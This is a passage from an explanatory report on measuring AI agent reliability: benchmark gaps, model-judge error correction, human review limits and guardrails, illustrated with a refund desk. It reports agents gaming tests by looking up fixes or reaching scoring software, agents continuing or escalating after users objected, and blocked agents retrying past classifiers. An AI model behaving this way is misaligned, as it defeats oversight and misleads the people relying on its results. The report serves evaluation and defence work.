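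Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. The average score from maintainers was 35 percentage points below the average from automated tests before this adjustment, and still 24 points below after it.

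Maintainers rejected half of the passing changes, some because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and others because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Whether problems with style and conventions count as failures depends on the owner's definition of failure. A company that has to maintain the code for ten years will probably count them, while someone who needs a script for one afternoon won't. The agents also got only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback. Stricter tests of whether the code works would therefore close only part of the gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers.

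An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its runs on 18 tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the model's changes, including four that had passed the tests, and judged none fit to merge as they were. One of the four had a fault in its core function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that fixing a change that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the human developers had needed for a whole task.

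Both studies used models that are now old, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap remained in 2026, but its size varied a lot between models. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic success rate and a stricter one that also requires good design. GPT-5.5 led on the basic rate, with 56.8% to Claude Fable 5's 46.5%. But Claude Fable 5 led on the stricter rate, with 29.1% to GPT-5.5's 15.9%, so a buyer who relied on the basic rate would have chosen the model that did worse when design counted.

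Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the maintainers' standard into an automated benchmark called FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers each spent more than 40 hours on a task from their own project and turned their reasons for accepting or rejecting a change into checks. A change that fails any blocking check scores zero. Otherwise, its score is weighted across all the checks, including those for style and readability.

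One task is to add a function that prints all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was correct, so it would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made printing the whole warning through the function a blocking check.

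Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking checks. Many of these checks test thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one part of the code also fixed it in a similar part. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Since no change can score more than 1, a score of 49.1% means at least 49.1% of changes passed every blocking check, and the true share is probably higher.

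A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that code is correct either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project accepted, partly because Cognition's reviews kept finding edge cases that the accepted code handled badly. One automated review found a security vulnerability in a project's accepted code.

### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent can also pass a test in a way its testers did not intend. In the 2025 study, METR excluded runs in which the agent had looked up the human developer's fix on GitHub. The Berkeley audit showed that an agent may not need to attempt the task at all if it can access the scoring software.

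Lenient tests have a similar effect, even if the agent isn't trying to exploit them. Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, an 80.3% score includes passes on at least a third of the broken ones. An incomplete fix could pass some of these because the tests covered so little of the requested feature. OpenAI's human reviewers put 9.4% of the whole benchmark in this category, while the investigator agents put only 4.1% there.

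FrontierCode's builders test their own checks before releasing a task. Each task's author imitates a lazy programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or unfinished solution, and the coding agent Devin looks for further loopholes. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one, to see if the checks wrongly reject it. If an agent has to write tests, the benchmark runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. This exposes tests that pass whatever the code does.

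Lu, Pan and colleagues report 81% fewer wrongly accepted solutions on Cognition's FrontierCode than on SWE-bench Pro. Cognition made this measurement itself, and it keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them in training. Outsiders therefore have less information for judging the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info". A company has an advantage with its own suite because it can keep the tasks secret and still inspect every one.

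The refund agent could also pass without verifying the customer's identity. If a test checks the database for the entry "identity verified", and the agent can write that entry itself, the test measures only whether the agent wrote it. The owner should have the identity-check tool write the entry and should deny the agent permission to change it.

### What a formal proof can guarantee

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a unit test covers one input at a time. Engineers write a specification, which is an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the program meets it. Software called a proof checker verifies every step. If the checker accepts the proof, the program can't violate the specification as long as the proof's assumptions hold, and engineers don't need thousands of clean test runs to support that claim.

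The guarantee covers only what the specification requires. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires it to return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Omitting that requirement is the same kind of mistake as writing a lenient test, though a specification is usually shorter than a test suite and easier to review in full.

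Engineers could prove that the refund agent's refund tool never pays more than the order cost, or that its database returns only the logged-in customer's records, because these tools are ordinary programs with exact rules. But the second proof assumes that the login is correct, so a customer's records could still be exposed if the login system connected the conversation to the wrong customer.

Proving properties of the agent's own choices is much harder. Model checking, one method of formal verification, needs an explicit model of all the states a system can be in, and Bhardwaj considers this infeasible for agents that work in natural language. There is also no exact definition of a correct explanation or a fair reading of an ambiguous policy. Proof can therefore show that the tools meet some strict requirements, but the owner still has to test how the agent uses them. Proof is more useful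 for coding agents, which can submit a proof along with their code so that the reviewer can concentrate on whether the specification is right.

### How well model judges agree with experts

Studies of model judges often report how frequently the judge agrees with experts, but this figure can be high even if the judge is useless. For example, if experts consider 96% of an agent's refunds correct, a judge that passes every refund agrees with them 96% of the time and catches no errors. The agent's owner needs to know the share of real failures the judge flags (its catch rate) and the share of good work it flags (its false-flag rate).

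Both rates vary with the task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar comments. On pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (97%).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much weaker judges on exam questions. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by subtracting its false-flag rate from its catch rate, which gives 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is no better than guessing. As a judge, Gemma 4 31B scored about 0.65 on answers to maths questions. On biology questions, it scored 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3.

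Researchers have documented systematic biases in model judges, including preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position and for their own output. A judge favouring an older model from its own family can't fully explain the low score on Gemma 3's answers, because Mistral Large, from a different company, had an even lower score on them (0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers). Whatever the cause, a judge that works well on one agent's output may work badly on another's.

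Judges also tend to be too lenient. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) cites work by Jain and colleagues (2025) in which judges correctly rejected fewer than 25% of bad answers. The paper itself studies a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, comparing the agent's automated checks with human review of simulated conversations. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the system had flagged none.

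The judge had described many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the rubric had categories only for understanding the request, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". These scores also could not block a release, because the release check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

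Such a fault is easy to fix, and any agent's owner can look for it by planting a known failure and seeing whether it blocks the release. Some of the errors would still be difficult for a judge that scores one reply at a time. One customer mentioned a newly discovered dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To evaluate the agent's reply, the judge has to compare the allergy with what is already in the cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge a record of how the cart and other data change during the conversation.

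The study covers one agent and includes more complicated orders than ordinary traffic would, so the judge might do better in normal use. Human review is also an imperfect standard. When two people independently labelled 80 of the conversations, one found 15 defective and the other found 9, with 8 in common.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the owner knows both error rates, simple algebra can correct a measured failure rate. Let t be the true failure rate, c the judge's catch rate and w its false-flag rate. The judge flags a share c of the failures and a share w of the good work, so the share of all cases that it flags is

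r = tc + (1 − t)w

Solving for t gives

t = (r − w) / (c − w)

Suppose a judge flags 8% of cases, catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good work. The true failure rate is then (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, which is half the rate at which the judge flags cases. In 1,000 cases, the judge flags 32 of the 40 failures and 48 of the 960 good results, so most of its 80 flags are false.

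Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates and requires c to be greater than w. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw figure can be too high or too low. This judge overstates the failure rate of any agent that fails less than 20% of the time and understates it for any that fails more often.

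The owner has to estimate c and w by running the judge on cases that people have labelled, and errors in those estimates change the corrected failure rate. If the true false-flag rate is 3% instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate is 6.5%. If it is 7%, the corrected rate is 1.4%. The catch rate matters much less here, since changing it to 70% or 90% gives a corrected rate of 4.6% or 3.5%, respectively.

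To combine these uncertainties, Lee and colleagues use a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)²w(1 − w)/g + t²c(1 − c)/b] / (c − w)²

Here n is the number of cases the judge has scored, g the number of labelled good cases and b the number of labelled failures. With 10,000 scored cases, 200 labelled good cases and 100 labelled failures, the 95% interval around 4% runs from about 0% to 8%. About 96% of the variance comes from the false-flag rate, so scoring more cases with the judge would hardly narrow the interval. Increasing the labelled good cases to 2,000 would narrow it to roughly 2.5% to 5.5%, which is still too wide to show that the agent meets a limit of 1 in 20.

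*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* simulates the uncertainty instead of using the formula. It draws a new random sample of the papers and new values for the two error rates, applies the correction, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

With a judge like this one, the correction can also waste human labels. To find 2,000 good cases in ordinary traffic, people would have to label about 2,080 cases. Counting the failures among them would give an interval of about 3.2% to 4.8%, which is narrower than the corrected one and low enough to meet the limit. A better method, PPI++, starts from the human count and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's flag rates on labelled and unlabelled cases. For this judge, that would narrow the human-only interval by at most about 16%, however many extra cases the judge scored. Judges are more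 useful here if they make fewer errors or if human labels are very expensive.

Dividing by (c − w)² makes the correction unstable for weak judges. If c − w falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the interval becomes three times as wide. The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new cases as on the labelled ones. In Fiedler's study, reusing one model's error rates for another made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. The owner of the refund agent therefore needs to label some cases from each new version instead of measuring the judge once and reusing the result.

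### Rare failures

The correction does not work for rare failures, because false flags far outnumber real ones. At the refund agent's limit of 1 exposure in 10,000 requests, the same judge would flag 5.0075% of conversations, compared with 5% if there were no exposures. To tell these rates apart, the owner would have to know the false-flag rate to within 0.0075 percentage points, which would take about 32 million labelled good cases.

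If a judge flags nothing, the formula gives a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate. This is the result for the batch in which people found 23 defects and the automated system found none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flag rate of zero from such a system gives no information about the true rate unless people have checked the work independently.

The owner can still use the judge as a filter if someone reads every conversation it flags. False flags then take time to read but don't distort the count, so only the catch rate affects the result. If the judge catches 80% of exposures, about 37,500 runs without a confirmed exposure would support the limit of 1 in 10,000, compared with about 30,000 for a perfect checker. Someone would have to read about 1,900 flagged conversations. The owner would also have to measure the catch rate on test conversations with planted exposures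 that resemble those the agent might really cause.

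## Human review of agent work

Someone has to read the conversations that automated checks flag, and in many companies people also check unflagged work. Human review can serve two purposes. Reading a random sample of last month's refunds gives an estimate of the failure rate, while approving each refund before the money goes out is meant to prevent failures. A sample can be small and can wait until the end of the month, but approval has to come before the action and cover every request that could do harm.

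### How companies use human review

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. Of the 31 people who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% said they relied on people checking the agent's work and 52% on model judges. With so few answers, the true share relying on people could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%, even if the sample were random. The sample wasn't random, because many respondents came through the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

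Teams often rely on people to judge an agent's work when they have no tests for it. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set and relied on comparisons in live use and on feedback from users and experts. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatments, and the team may learn of a mistake only when an approval is delayed or money is lost. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most 10.

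The 74% covers both jobs of human review, with experts grading answers during development and engineers deciding whether to carry out an agent's recommendation. The interviewed teams that used model judges combined the two jobs sensibly by having the judge rate its confidence in each response, sending the low-confidence ones to experts, and having people check a random share of the rest.

Young companies seem to do less human review. Lu and colleagues invited 50 companies linked to a startup accelerator to take their AlphaEval survey in December 2025 and January 2026, and 27 replied. Nine of those relied entirely on inspecting a small set of "golden samples" by hand. Five had dedicated testers and put substantial human effort into review, while three left testing to users after release. If a company inspects 30 golden samples and finds nothing wrong, its failure rate could still be as high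 as 9.5% (at 95% confidence).

### What a monthly sample can measure

Suppose the refund desk's owner has someone read 300 of each month's 10,000 requests, chosen at random. That is enough to check the limit on wrong amounts. If the reader finds at most 8 refunds of the wrong amount, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 20.

The same sample is almost useless for checking data exposures. As with a 300-run test, the chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests is 3%. If the agent exposed data ten times in a month, which is ten times the limit, there would still be a 74% chance that the reviewer saw none of those cases. Collecting the roughly 30,000 clean requests needed to verify the limit would take 100 months, and the company would surely have replaced the model by then.

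The owner could have the reader look at suspicious requests instead. This finds more failures per hour, but the share of failures among suspicious requests is a poor estimate of the share among all requests. Reviewing some suspicious requests and a random sample of the rest solves this problem. Suppose that a clerk reviews all 500 requests on which the agent reported low confidence, and corrects 100 wrong refunds before payment. Another reader checks a random 300 of the other 9,500 and finds 3 wrong. At that rate, the 9,500 requests contain about 95 wrong refunds, which took effect because nobody reviewed them beforehand. The agent therefore got about 195 of the 10,000 requests wrong. The estimate of 95 is rough because the sample contained only 3 errors, but even its 95% upper limit of about 240 is well within the 500 that the owner allows.

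All of this assumes that the readers recognise wrong refunds. If they miss some, the count is too low, as it is when a model judge misses some.

### From the detection rate to the residual rate

If an agent fails at a rate p and reviewers catch a fraction d of the failures, the residual failure rate (the rate of failures that still take effect) is p(1 − d). If an agent would expose data in 1 in 1,000 requests, reviewers would have to catch 90% of those cases to reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000.

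Here d has to be the share of all failures that review stops in time, which is easy to overestimate. A failure must reach a reviewer, the reviewer must notice it, and the reviewer's objection must stop it. If 80% of failures reach a reviewer, reviewers notice 80% of those, and their objections stop 90% of the ones they notice, d is only about 58%.

Some failures never reach a reviewer because users turn review off. The coding agent Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If failures are spread evenly across sessions, even a perfect reviewer could stop at most three quarters of them.

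People who notice a failure can't always stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses incidents in which people failed to halt an agent. Some agents finished a consequential action without pausing for approval, or acted faster than anyone could react. Among agents with relatively little autonomy, the most common pattern was that the user objected and the agent carried on or escalated, which happened in 25 of 42 incidents. A refund desk can avoid this by making the payment system wait for a clerk's approval, so that a refusal takes effect whatever the agent does next.

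### How many errors people catch

In the largest recent experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them it was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. At that detection rate, human approval would reduce failures from 10 in 1,000 to about 8.6.

Real users may do better than the testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automated check as the default. Still, the detection rate would have to be several times higher before anyone could rely on the clerk in the refund example to meet the stricter limit.

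People did better on code they had time to examine, but they still left most of the defects unfixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they found and fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases (39%).

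In 65 of the other 71 attempts, participants did some checking beyond the required minimum, so laziness explains little of why these attempts went wrong. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its code. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in 5 of those the participant looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant.

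One of the defects was in a program that was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. A reviewer needs some idea of what might be wrong to think of that test.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed, so a company that chooses reviewers for that experience may be using the wrong criterion.

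*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied people working with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first of three small studies, 12 participants could watch the agent, edit its plan and take over. Even so, 10 of 12 completed attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. A clerk who approves refunds from the agent's summary could make the same mistake, so the clerk's screen should show the order record itself.

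### When the agent improves

Detection rates vary widely depending on the error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task. An average detection rate therefore applies only to the mix of errors it was measured on, and a new version of the agent can change that mix.

Suppose the refund agent proposes a wrong amount 10% of the time. Half of these errors are obvious, such as $600 for a $60 order, and the clerk catches 90% of them. The other half are plausible, and the clerk catches 10% of them. Overall, the clerk catches half of the errors, so 5% of refunds are still wrong after review. A new model then eliminates the obvious errors, which lowers the agent's error rate to 5%. An owner who assumes the clerk still catches half would expect 2.5% of refunds to be wrong after review. The actual figure is 4.5%, because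 the clerk catches only 10% of the plausible errors that remain.

A second reviewer helps less than one might hope because both reviewers tend to miss the plausible errors. If two clerks each caught a random half of the errors, together they would catch 75%. With the original mix of glaring and plausible errors, they would catch 59%.

### Over-trust and approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reported a figure of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine.

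The drop in detection during a session is better evidence. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers who click quickly may also reach more prompts, so part of the drop could be because they made up more of the testers who remained. Either way, the clerk probably gives the five-hundredth refund of the week less attention than the first, and a detection rate measured over half an hour with a fresh reviewer would overstate the rate for the whole week.

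Reviewers also don't seem to know when they have missed something. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failed attempts. Asking clerks how sure they are would be a poor way to decide which refunds need a second look. Review time may be more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the fix.

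A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after one in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is suggestive at best. If it holds up, people reviewing good agents may miss more defects, because they see long runs of correct work.

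*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such lapses are a predictable result of how companies build and deploy agents. It draws on decades of automation research, including the finding that people accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong. People are also more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. Over time, reviewers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the skill to judge it. The paper recommends deliberate pauses in the agent's work, training in the signs of fatigue, and rotation of reviewers. On a refund desk, the clerk could work out the amount for some requests before seeing the agent's proposal, which would also keep the clerk in practice.

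It is a position paper, and it reviews evidence for the problem more than tests of these remedies. Improving review by design has proved hard. After their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With so few participants, the test could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but the added confidence suggests that a review screen shouldn't be judged by how much reviewers like it.

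### Disagreement between reviewers

Two attentive reviewers may still disagree about what counts as an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's standards were subjective and changed as they watched the agent work. One participant noticed a mistake in a list of recipes and decided it was acceptable. A clerk may similarly come to accept refunds that are a dollar off, so the owner needs a written definition of failure for the reviewers as well as the software.

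Disagreement between reviewers can be used to estimate how many defects they miss. Two people who labelled a drinks-ordering agent's conversations found 15 and 9 defective ones, with 8 in common. The first person found 8 of the second person's 9 (89%), and the second found 8 of the first person's 15 (53%). If they worked independently and every defect they reported was real, there were about 17 defective conversations in total (15 × 9 / 8). Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate of defective conversations is too low if some defects are hard for everyone to see.

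### Testing the reviewers

The more direct method is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If a clerk catches all 29 planted errors, the owner can be 95% confident that the clerk detects at least 90% of such errors, and so misses at most 10%. Suppose the owner has also shown, with about 3,000 clean test runs, that the agent exposes data less than once in 1,000 requests. Multiplying the two limits puts the rate of exposures that get past the clerk below 1 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence. This appears to take far fewer runs than the 30,000 needed to show the same limit by testing the agent alone.

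Much of the saving depends on how densely the owner plants the errors. A clerk who sees 29 planted exposures in one afternoon will soon start looking for them and catch a higher share than in normal work. If the owner planted them at 1 in 1,000 requests, as rare as real errors might be, the clerk would have to read 29,000 requests to see all 29. Planting 1 in 100 requires 2,900 requests, or about nine days of the desk's traffic, and is probably a reasonable compromise.

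The owner can partly solve this by planting errors permanently, so that any extra vigilance they cause is also present in normal work. Planted errors could also help train reviewers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed, although practice may explain some of the increase. The planted errors still have to resemble the agent's real ones, including those that look plausible, and approving one must not send anything to a customer.

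### Review capacity

Reading all 10,000 monthly refund requests at three minutes each takes 500 hours, or the full-time work of about three clerks. If the number of requests grows tenfold, the company has to employ about 30 clerks, cut the time per request to 18 seconds, or leave most requests unread.

*Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports, from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If a colleague could read one engineer's daily output in 20 minutes in 2024, reading an engineer's daily output at the same pace would now take over 15 hours. The filing doesn't define a contribution, and some of the growth may be code that nobody needs to read closely, such as generated tests. But even if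 the true increase were a tenth as large, reading everything as carefully as before would take over four times as long.

When reviewers can't read everything, the share of errors they stop depends on what they choose to read. Suppose the desk grows to 100,000 requests a month and the clerks can still read only 10,000. If they read a random tenth and catch 80% of the errors in it, they stop 8% of all errors. If a ranking, such as one based on the agent's stated confidence, puts half of all errors into the tenth they read, they stop 40%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the amount of review an agent needs to reach a target as a measurable burden of oversight. Its example is the pair of almost equally accurate clinical agents in *READY or Not*, one of which would need 960 more reviews per 10,000 cases than the other.

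The owner also has to test such a ranking, and the current evidence on agents' stated confidence isn't encouraging. The owner can estimate how many errors remain in the unread requests by reviewing a random sample of them.

### Errors that are easy to see and undo

Defenders of human review can reply that these experiments concentrate on hidden errors, and that review works well when errors are obvious and reversible. There is decent evidence for this. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily dealt with defects that made the supplied checks fail. But this test was easy because a comment explained the problem and participants couldn't submit the task until the checks passed.

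People also review more carefully when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some users will have rejected a plan because they changed their minds about what to build, but the rejections still show that people read the plans. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of agents on three experiments. The agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the person often noticed from plots that a result made no scientific sense. The person detected only 12% to 26% of the errors made by the team's specialist agents, but those included problems that called for scientific judgement.

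If a mistake can be undone, the reviewer doesn't have to catch it beforehand. Anthropic's automated mode lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without any check, because version control records the changes and a developer can review them later. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed get a similar benefit by restricting what the agent can change. One agent investigates faults in live systems but can only read data from those systems and write a report, and an engineer decides what to do.

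Anthropic's experiment weakens this reply. 86% of testers approved the dangerous commands, even though the danger was clear to anyone who read them. A failed check interrupts the work, but a dangerous command appears in the same box as dozens of harmless ones, so a reviewer who has stopped reading the prompts will miss it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if they read those few changes much more carefully than the testers read their prompts.

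On the refund desk, a clerk can easily catch wrong amounts by comparing two numbers, and the company can still correct a mistake a week later. Human review is poorly suited to exposures of private data, because the clerk would have to spot one wrong address among thousands of ordinary messages before a customer reads the message.

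## Guardrails as part of the system under test

Software can check every message and database request before it takes effect, which no clerk could do for 10,000 requests a month. These guardrails change which of the agent's failures reach a customer, so the owner has to test them together with the agent.

### Where guardrails act

| Guardrail | Where it acts | Example on the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
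| Limited permissions | in the database or payment system | the database returns only the current customer's records |
| Read-only access | in the agent's tools | the agent can draft a refund but not issue one |
| Sandbox | around the whole agent | the agent works on a copy of the order data, cut off from other systems |
| Rule-based check | between the agent and a tool | the payment tool refuses any amount above the order price |
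| Classifier | between the agent and a tool | a model blocks messages that seem to contain someone else's data |
| Required confirmation | before selected actions | a payment waits until a clerk approves it |
| Rollback | after the action | the company cancels a wrong refund before the bank pays it |

Limited permissions, read-only access and sandboxes make certain actions impossible. Classifiers and human confirmation leave actions possible and are used to detect the bad ones. A rule-based check can do either. Refusing any refund above the order price makes such refunds impossible, but blocking every message with an unfamiliar postcode is only a guess about which messages are bad. Rollback happens after the action and helps only if someone notices the failure while the company can still undo it.

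Limits and detectors need different evidence. For a limit, the owner has to show that it is switched on and covers every route to the forbidden action. One forbidden action that succeeds in a test refutes that claim. For a detector, the owner has to measure how many bad actions it misses and how many good ones it blocks, as with a model judge.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change, and it has to request approval to go further. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent answers these requests instead of a person. According to OpenAI's documentation, only the reviewer changes, and the sandbox stays the same. OpenAI reports that sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often, and that the second agent approves around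 99% of what it reviews. That approval rate doesn't show what share of harmful requests the second agent misses, because calculating that would require knowing how many of the requests were harmful.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* rely heavily on limits on what their agents can do. One team's agent has the same permissions as the person using it. Others let an agent write changes in a sandbox, where rule-based checks run before anything reaches the live system. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers also fixed the agent's workflow in advance.

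### The residual rate and shared failures

If the refund agent would expose data once in 1,000 requests, a classifier that misses 10% of exposures in outgoing messages lowers the rate to 1 in 10,000, the same as a clerk who catches 90%. That is exactly the owner's limit. But the 10% miss rate was probably measured on made-up exposures, and the agent may go wrong mainly where exposures are also hard to spot, for example when two customers share a surname. If the classifier misses half of the agent's real exposures, the rate is 1 in 2,000, or five exposures a month instead of one.

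Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for this. If two systems err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both err is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, both fail together in 0.5% of cases if the errors are independent and in 5% if they overlap completely. When failures are rare, even a correlation that looks negligible can make a guardrail much less useful. In the refund example, the error rates are 0.1% for the agent and 10% for the classifier. A correlation of only 0.04 raises the residual rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. At 0.095, the highest correlation possible with these rates, the classifier catches none of the agent's errors.

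Language models share errors. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor didn't reduce it further. A guardrail checks an agent's work rather than continuing it, so the overlap between an agent and its guardrail could be quite different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among models from the same developer and among accurate models, which suggests that the correlation could grow as models improve.

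Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models judge the same true and false statements. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors but hardly changed how often both accepted a false statement. By one method the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and by another it was 8.4% and 8.9%. For an owner choosing a model as a checker, accuracy probably matters more than family. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) makes the general point that layers of defence that fail for the same reasons give little more protection than a single layer.

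People and classifiers can also share blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands, the automated check missed 116. The human testers had refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with about 15% of the commands the check caught. With both in place, 110 commands would have gone through.

A blocked agent is also more likely to get past the classifier if it keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 27%. Claude Code therefore goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

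### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of exposures and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. If the agent attempts 10 exposures in a month of 10,000 requests, the classifier blocks 9 of them, along with about 100 harmless requests. Only about 8% of the blocked requests are exposures.

A clerk could feasibly read all 109 blocked requests in about five and a half hours, but after finding nothing wrong with 11 out of 12, the clerk might start releasing them unread. Even a classifier that caught every exposure would raise the share of blocked requests that are real exposures only to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

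False alarms also add up when a guardrail checks every action. If the agent takes 20 actions per request and each action has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the guardrail interrupts 18% of harmless requests at least once.

*TACT-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which a model-based guardrail blocked a customer's refund three times. The back office had already approved the refund, and the assistant had confirmed the customer's identity and read back the amount. The guardrail blocked the payment because it found no separate proof that someone had reviewed the claim, although under the policy the approval was that proof. The assistant eventually handed the customer to a human agent, and the refund was never paid.

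### Published miss and false-alarm rates

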